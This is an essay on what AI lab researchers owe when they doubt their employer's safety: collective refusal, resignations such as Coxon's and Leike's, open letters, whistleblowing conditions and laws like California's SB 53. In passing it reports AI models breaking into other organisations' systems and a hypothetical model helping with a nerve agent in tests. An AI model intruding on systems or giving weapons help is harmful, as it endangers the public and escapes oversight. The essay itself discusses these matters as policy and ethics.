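Refusals may change a lab's decision only above a certain number. If a lab will postpone a model when 300 people refuse to work on it, 299 refusals achieve nothing, and 299 people may lose their jobs. A tester might think that her refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 300th, and that the delay would remove 500 units of risk. Refusing would then remove 0.5 units on average, more than the 0.23 she achieves by staying. If only 20 of her colleagues are willing to refuse, her chance of being the 300th is almost zero. One solution is for everyone to secretly sign a promise to refuse once 300 people have signed.

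Even without such a promise, it helps to know what other people think. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports a 2026 attempt to share that information between companies. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement for military use of its models, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The signatories accused officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

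### Acting together

The best precedent for a joint refusal comes from biology. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them. The signatories also asked for official guidelines and an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists did postpone the experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. American guidelines followed in 1976.

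These biologists had several advantages over AI researchers. Their field was small, some of its leaders had signed the letter, and much of the work depended on public money. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues objected. No industry yet had billions of dollars at stake, and scientists who waited knew that a meeting was only months away. Many also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if they didn't act first. The moratorium shows that researchers can stop together, but under conditions that AI labs don't have.

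In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest was probably the main reason, though the press coverage was also embarrassing and the contract was small. But the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its rule against weapons. The employees changed what their own company did for several years but probably did little to stop the project.

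The most successful threat to resign from a frontier lab was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to make AI safer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. He was back within five days. The employees risked much less than most people who threaten to quit, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Investors were also pressing for his return. Still, OpenAI clearly couldn't have replaced nearly all its staff at once.

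The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more signatories than Berg's, but they asked for less. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, 28 July. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs, and included Dario Amodei. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that these tools were for slowing down if that ever became necessary. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to stop any work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety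 slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories also accepted that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage.

Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, unlike the Maven signatories, who were contradicting theirs. The letter is useful evidence of how widely people in the industry share the worry, but poor evidence that employees can force their managers to do anything.

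Nolan reported in September that more than 1,300 people had signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response. But the companies were also investigating how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have been a reason to pause even if nobody had signed. The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce. It would be more informative to know whether any signatories had refused to work on a model, and whether their managers had then delayed it.

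Some people want lab staff to go further. *Do you work at an AI lab?* includes a proposal for a strike until the companies move their researchers from capabilities to safety. One participant thought that strikers would lose their jobs, though a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The proposer replied that no lab would want the publicity of firing a group of expensive researchers for trying to prevent a catastrophe. Another suggestion was a union, which could bind its members to a promise more firmly than an open letter can. One supporter of the idea admitted that a union might also put salaries ahead of preventing extinction.

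### The people who left OpenAI's Superalignment team

Resignations are much more common than strikes. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) says that two key members of the team accused the company of putting financial gain before safety. Of the two, Leike was the one who complained in public. He said that his team had struggled to get computing power, and he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety research. Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence that the company would build safe AI.

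OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other groups. Sutskever had also been the company's chief scientist. *OpenAI exodus*, a collection of statements from that month, includes Altman's announcement that a colleague would take over that role. So OpenAI immediately refilled one of Sutskever's jobs and abolished the other. This suggests that *r* in the replacement formula may be lower for safety work than for the research a company depends on to make its products.

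Later that month, OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board. This may have been a response to the resignations, but the company had also recently begun training a new model and had good reason to reassure the public. Sutskever's reasons for leaving are uncertain too, because six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman, who was then reinstated. Leike soon joined Anthropic and continued his research there, so his departure reduced safety work at OpenAI more than it did overall.

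The departures divided people on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one commenter argued that even if the company had gone badly wrong, it was better to have more safety-conscious people there than fewer. Someone replied that the leavers had presumably thought of this, which made it alarming that they had left anyway. This is a good point, because someone who has spent years inside a lab has a better idea than outsiders do of how much good a safety team can achieve there. But outsiders can't always tell whether someone left because the work was hopeless or because he had quarrelled with his boss.

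### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril, from AI and from much else, and according to Semafor he said that the people he worked with faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He made no specific demand that the company could meet or refuse. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. His departure shouldn't be blamed for this, since the company gave other reasons and a revision of that size takes longer than two weeks. But there is no sign that his departure slowed the company down.

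Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew a far larger response. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. News reports differ on when he announced his resignation. Nolan gives Monday, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives 9 September, which was a Wednesday. The ID of his post on X encodes the time he sent it, a few minutes after midnight UTC on 9 September, or about five in the afternoon on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco, where he was.

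Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He called for the labs to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also challenged the replacement argument. SDP Noticias' *Jacob Coxon renuncia a Anthropic y deja la industria* reported that he asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to ask for different conditions. He objected to the race more than to any particular misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners.

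Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump, however, said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Altman's idea of slowing down was rather limited. He told reporters that month that investing more in safety would let OpenAI "continue to progress model capability a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

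Coxon can't take credit for all of this. AI models had been breaking into real companies all summer, and more than a thousand lab employees had already signed the July letter. In the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in. His critics say people connected to effective altruism promoted his resignation to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own, and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his message. He may well have been sincere and also become famous partly because a well-organised network was ready to help.

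His absence probably mattered very little. Hindustan Times describes him as one of hundreds of similar people in Silicon Valley's AI companies. If his pretraining work added one unit of risk and his replacement would add as much, a 90% chance of replacing him means that his leaving removed 0.1 units of risk on average. Almost everything else he achieved came from explaining why he had left, which the formula does not include.

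Sharma's and Coxon's resignations bear on different duties. Sharma was doing safety work, so his case raises the question of whether someone may stop doing it. Coxon had spent his career making models more capable, and someone who does that may have a duty to stop even if she has no duty to take up safety work. The contrast is imperfect because, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had moved to safety research a week before he resigned. He had therefore already taken the step that defenders of staying would have recommended.

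He later said at a Stanford event, reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. He didn't rule out going back to a lab. (He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months too early, but he kept his OpenAI shares and agreed that they were blood money.) His resignation reached 100 million people, and he still can't tell whether leaving did more good than staying. Someone who leaves quietly will find it even harder to tell.

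### Those who agreed and stayed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science, wrote that people there really did believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who led its Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking only for himself, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

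According to The Next Web, Coxon decided that fear of a worse competitor wasn't a good enough reason to keep working, while Hubinger decided it was. That may be too simple, because the two men also had different jobs. If Hubinger's research makes a catastrophe less likely, he has a reason to stay that has nothing to do with the race. Coxon's three years of work on pretraining gave him no such reason.

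Their statements also made Coxon harder to dismiss. A company can easily suggest that a young researcher who left after four months didn't understand its plans, but it can't say this about the person in charge of alignment science. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, though, and might have written nothing that week if he had stayed. All three contributed to the public reaction, and there is no sensible way to separate their contributions. The reaction therefore doesn't prove that worried researchers should quit, because it depended partly on people who stayed.

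### What the labs fear

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections and resignations can change what companies do, partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep good people and hire new ones. Coxon, more cynically, told his Stanford audience that the labs want to go as fast as they can and talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, the threat of resignations mostly affects what the labs say.

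A lab that fears an exodus knows it can't replace all its staff at once. It can cope with one resignation at a time, and most cause little trouble. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and his departure set off no comparable argument. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October and criticised its attitude to risk. One researcher's resignation will probably not start a national debate.

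Staying isn't entirely up to the researcher either. News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on monitoring its models. They believe they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and one of its executives told staff that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Wiblin thinks the reasons the three say they were given look like pretexts, but he notes that OpenAI has alleged a more serious breach of trust without explaining it. Until more is known, their case doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, but it does show that a researcher who stays in order to speak up from inside can't count on still having her job when she needs to do so, whatever legal protection she has.

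The tester in the invented case has a less careful successor, but this favours staying only if she is still better at the job than he would be. Suppose exhaustion has halved the number of faults she catches, so that *b* is 0.5 instead of 1. A successor who is 80% as good as she was at her best would now do 1.6 times as much good as she does. If the other numbers in the first example stay the same, the result falls from 0.23 to −0.27, and she would make the world safer by leaving the job to him.

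A tester who is leaving because the lab ignores her findings should talk to the other testers before she gives notice. The lab can easily fill one vacancy, but if the whole team is ready to leave, the lab will have to start listening to them, postpone the release, or release a model that nobody has properly tested.

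## What researchers owe short of resigning

Short of resigning, a researcher who disagrees with her lab can object inside the company, refuse a task, say publicly what she thinks of the risk, report the company to an authority, talk to the press, or go on strike. Each step is a bigger break with her employer than the one before, and the personal consequences are usually worse. But in California, a safety tester who writes to the attorney general now has better legal protection than one who writes a critical blog post.

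The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty makes them complain for longer before they go. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. But managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

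Hirschman saw that people can't fully escape a public evil by leaving the organisation responsible for it. A researcher who quits a lab is still affected by what its models do, so she may stay too long, feeling more needed as things get worse. He thought this had happened to American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect the doubts, heard them politely and carried on. A tester should worry if her manager asks for her concerns at every release meeting and then approves the release each time.

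### Objecting and refusing

Objecting internally usually requires little sacrifice, so a researcher who sees a serious danger nearly always owes at least that. Her objection should be specific enough for somebody to answer. "It helped with a nerve agent in four of 50 trials, and nobody has repeated the test" is much harder to ignore than "I'm uneasy about this model." She should send the objection in writing to someone who can delay the release, and accept a good answer if she gets one.

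Refusing a task is a more serious step than objecting to it, and a researcher shouldn't take it every time she loses an argument. A nurse who dislikes the new rota should complain and then work it, but she must refuse to give a dose that she thinks will kill the patient. A tester should likewise refuse to sign a misleading report.

### Whether to call for a halt in public

In 2025, two writers started an argument online by saying that lab employees should say so publicly if they fear human extinction and would prefer an international ban on the most dangerous AI to the present race. The writers didn't ask these employees to resign. An employee could say that she wanted every lab to stop, including her own, and that she would do what good she could inside until then. The writers also wanted labs to let staff speak without punishment, and worried outsiders to distrust people who joined a lab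 without speaking out.

The case for candour is that politicians can't easily tell how dangerous AI is, and may take the apparent calm of the people building it as a sign that it is under control. Employees can also mislead each other by staying quiet. If 200 people at a lab would support a halt but each thinks she is almost alone, none of them will mention it. Speaking out may also protect the speaker, since she will find it harder to drift towards her employer's opinions after telling everyone her own.

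Some lab staff objected to the aim. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically unrealistic, that governments would probably implement it badly, and that the technical problems weren't hard enough to doom every current plan. Another participant had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but now thought a pause would be premature, because it might do more good later, with better evidence of the danger and AI systems to help with the research, and because calling for one too early could use up political support. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. It would be dishonest for these people to call for a halt, so only people who want one could have a duty to say so.

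The DeepMind researcher also worried about losing influence, and thought public statements would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers, who might start to see safety staff as troublemakers. Internal memos would probably work better. A critic replied that if a lab barred someone from discussing her research in public because she had briefly mentioned wanting everyone to stop, she should probably work elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, often without being able to name a consequence worth fearing. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, who was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement, said that expressing such views inside the company had caused little trouble.

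The DeepMind researcher would have been shocked to see more than 50 lab employees publicly ask for everyone to be stopped. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 didn't ask for a halt, so the prediction may still be right, but the letter left worried employees much less alone.

A duty not to mislead people about what one thinks is easier to defend than a duty to campaign for a halt. A tester who never speaks in public doesn't have to announce her views. But if she gives a cheerful interview about her team's progress while believing there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, she misleads her listeners, and one sentence would correct the impression. If the company won't let her say it, she can decline the interview.

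### A result missing from a safety report

Reporting a company to outsiders is a sharper break, because an employee uses what she learned at work against her employer. Richard De George, a philosopher of business, set out the best-known conditions for doing so in the early 1980s. He had written about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and he worried that people were starting to expect engineers to be moral heroes. He thought an employee may blow the whistle if she meets the first three of these conditions, and must do so only if she meets all five:

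1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. She has told her immediate superior.
3. If he did nothing effective, she has tried the company's other channels, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

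Suppose our tester recorded those four failures in 50 trials, but the published safety report leaves them out. She should first look for an innocent explanation. Engineers may have fixed the fault and tested the model again, or somebody may have removed details that would help a poisoner.

If she finds no such explanation, she can easily tell her superior, unless he is the one who removed the result. Trying every other channel takes longer. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to directors at least once a quarter. If the release is on Friday, she can't wait for an update or a report. De George's second and third conditions give the company a chance to correct itself, so it seems reasonable to drop them when there is no time for that.

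The uncertainty of the harm is a bigger problem. Suppose the fault has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is ten, but the attack probably won't happen. De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, so his condition, taken literally, would forbid warnings about any unlikely disaster. It makes more sense to ask whether the risk is serious. Even then, the risk is harder to estimate than it was for Ford, which could estimate deaths from crash statistics, because nobody has comparable statistics for attacks planned with AI.

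The fourth condition is hard to meet because her evidence is confidential. Copying the test logs could break her contract, and publishing them could give poisoners the instructions she is worried about. Without the logs, the public has only her word against the company's. She can avoid much of this difficulty by going to an authority that can demand the files and keep them secret, since she only has to tell it what to ask for.

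She also can't know whether speaking out will change anything. It would be odd if this removed her duty altogether, because employees would then have the least duty to criticise the companies that ignored criticism most stubbornly.

### Avoiding complicity

Michael Davis, who writes about engineering ethics, offered an alternative in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He pointed out that whistleblowers often suffer badly and seldom prevent the harm, so a duty to prevent harm doesn't explain their conduct very well. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. After it exploded, killing its crew of seven, Boisjoly gave investigators evidence that contradicted his company's account. His evidence came too late to save the crew, but by giving it he refused to help mislead the investigators.

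On Davis's account, an employee must reveal a serious wrong to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, if her voluntary work for the organisation would otherwise contribute to it. The duty applies only if she learned what she knows through that work, and if her beliefs about the wrong and her part in it are both justified and true.

This suits the tester's case better than De George's conditions do. She can't be sure the model will hurt anybody, but she can find out whether the report is misleading, and people trust it partly because of tests like hers. She doesn't have to predict that speaking out will succeed. Resigning wouldn't be enough, because the report would still rely on her work. But if engineers had in fact fixed the fault and repeated the test, she would have no duty to accuse the company. An honest mistake would excuse the accusation but not justify it, which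 gives her another reason to check first.

Davis asks too little of people who had no part in the wrong. A cleaner who finds the missing page in a bin hasn't contributed to the report, but if the page shows that thousands of people may die, she ought to tell somebody, for the same reason that a passer-by ought to rescue a drowning child. The tester could have this duty as well as the one Davis describes. Because she contributed to the report, she must correct it for the people who rely on it, as the professional codes would also call for. The size of the danger determines how much further she must go.

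### What the law protects

No single American law protects everyone who warns about AI. California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. The table compares the three, using the state law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the account of the federal bill in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

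| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force for breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
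| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Their employer or an authority, and in some cases the public | Their employer or an authority |

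SB 53 covers a safety tester but probably not an engineer who trains models, and it doesn't mention contractors. An older state law still protects the engineer if he reports that his company has broken SB 53, but he has less protection if he reports a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 also covers only extreme dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) favors the federal bill, which has no such threshold. The paper mentions an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of raising child-safety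 concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

But the tester has another route, which Sayidali and colleagues leave out of their comparison. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and forbids it to make materially misleading statements about those risks. If she has reasonable cause to believe that omitting the result breaks these rules, she may report the omission without showing that anyone will die. The company may redact a report to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed, so an honest redaction should be visible in the report.

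If the company punishes her, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This helps her considerably, since employers seldom admit to retaliation. The law may do less to change the company's behaviour. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one fine costs a large developer less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

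The EU directive goes further than SB 53 by protecting some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the directive concerns breaches of law, so it may not cover a danger that isn't yet illegal. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, and a tester in San Francisco probably can't rely on those against her American employer.

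Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill at the start of December. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the plans of Scott Wiener, a newly elected congressman who wrote several of California's AI laws.

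Congress could also weaken the protection that Californians already have. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's authors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Until Congress settles this, a researcher should get legal advice before she sends anything outside the company.

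### Secrecy agreements

Labs usually ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which stop them from revealing the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement is broader because it can bar even criticism based on public facts. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

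A promise of confidentiality has moral weight. Competitors have no right to a lab's methods, and nobody should publish a recipe for a nerve agent to prove that a model can write one. But an employer can't fairly ask for a promise to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens, so a promise that appears to cover this has very little force. A tester who finds such a danger should disclose only as much as her warning requires, to someone who can act on it.

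SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that block the reports it protects. It doesn't give employees a general right to criticise their company or send its documents to a journalist. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to stop employers using confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. Both additions would be sensible, because the bill currently protects only reports to employers and authorities.

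### The press and the picket line

The tester should normally go to the press only after an authority has failed to act, or when waiting for one would be too dangerous. Publicity can get results when officials don't, as it did for Kokotajlo, but a journalist can't order a company to delay a release. A story may also spread details that an official would keep secret, though the tester can often warn people that a result is missing without explaining how to reproduce it.

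A strike puts pressure on the company without revealing anything. It also places the heaviest burden on other people, because many of them must risk their jobs together. American labour law protects many strikes over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect strikers who object only to the product their company is building. To protect the public, strikers also have to make sure somebody keeps monitoring the models already in use, just as striking nurses keep emergency wards open. Because a strike is risky and needs many people, an individual researcher rarely has a duty to strike, though she may have a duty not to undermine colleagues who strike for a good reason.

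### How legal risk affects the duty

Legal risk excuses a researcher from speaking out when it is far greater than she could reasonably be expected to bear for the good it would do. Suppose talking to a newspaper would cost her $2 million and keep her in court for years, and would add little to what the attorney general already knows. She does nothing wrong by keeping quiet. But legal risk doesn't excuse her from telling the attorney general in the first place if SB 53 protects her report. Even a protected report carries some risk, since she could win her case and still struggle to find another job.

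Suppose the authorities have ignored her, thousands of people are in danger, and nobody else has the evidence. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't make silence permissible, because being sued is much less bad than letting thousands of people die. But if she has two children and a visa that depends on her job, she may be too frightened to speak, and that fear is a strong excuse. A researcher who wrongly believes that her contract forbids all reporting may also have an excuse. That second excuse is weaker in California, where frontier developers have to tell covered employees about their rights.

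An employer who frightens a researcher into silence doesn't share her excuse for it. A lab could release its staff from any agreement that stops them warning the public and still protect its trade secrets. Legislators could protect the engineers and contractors whom SB 53 leaves out, and anyone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act. Until labs and legislators do this, some researchers will have to choose between keeping their savings and giving a warning that other people need. If a tester keeps quiet because she can't afford to lose $2 million, most of the blame belongs to the people who made her silence a condition of keeping it.
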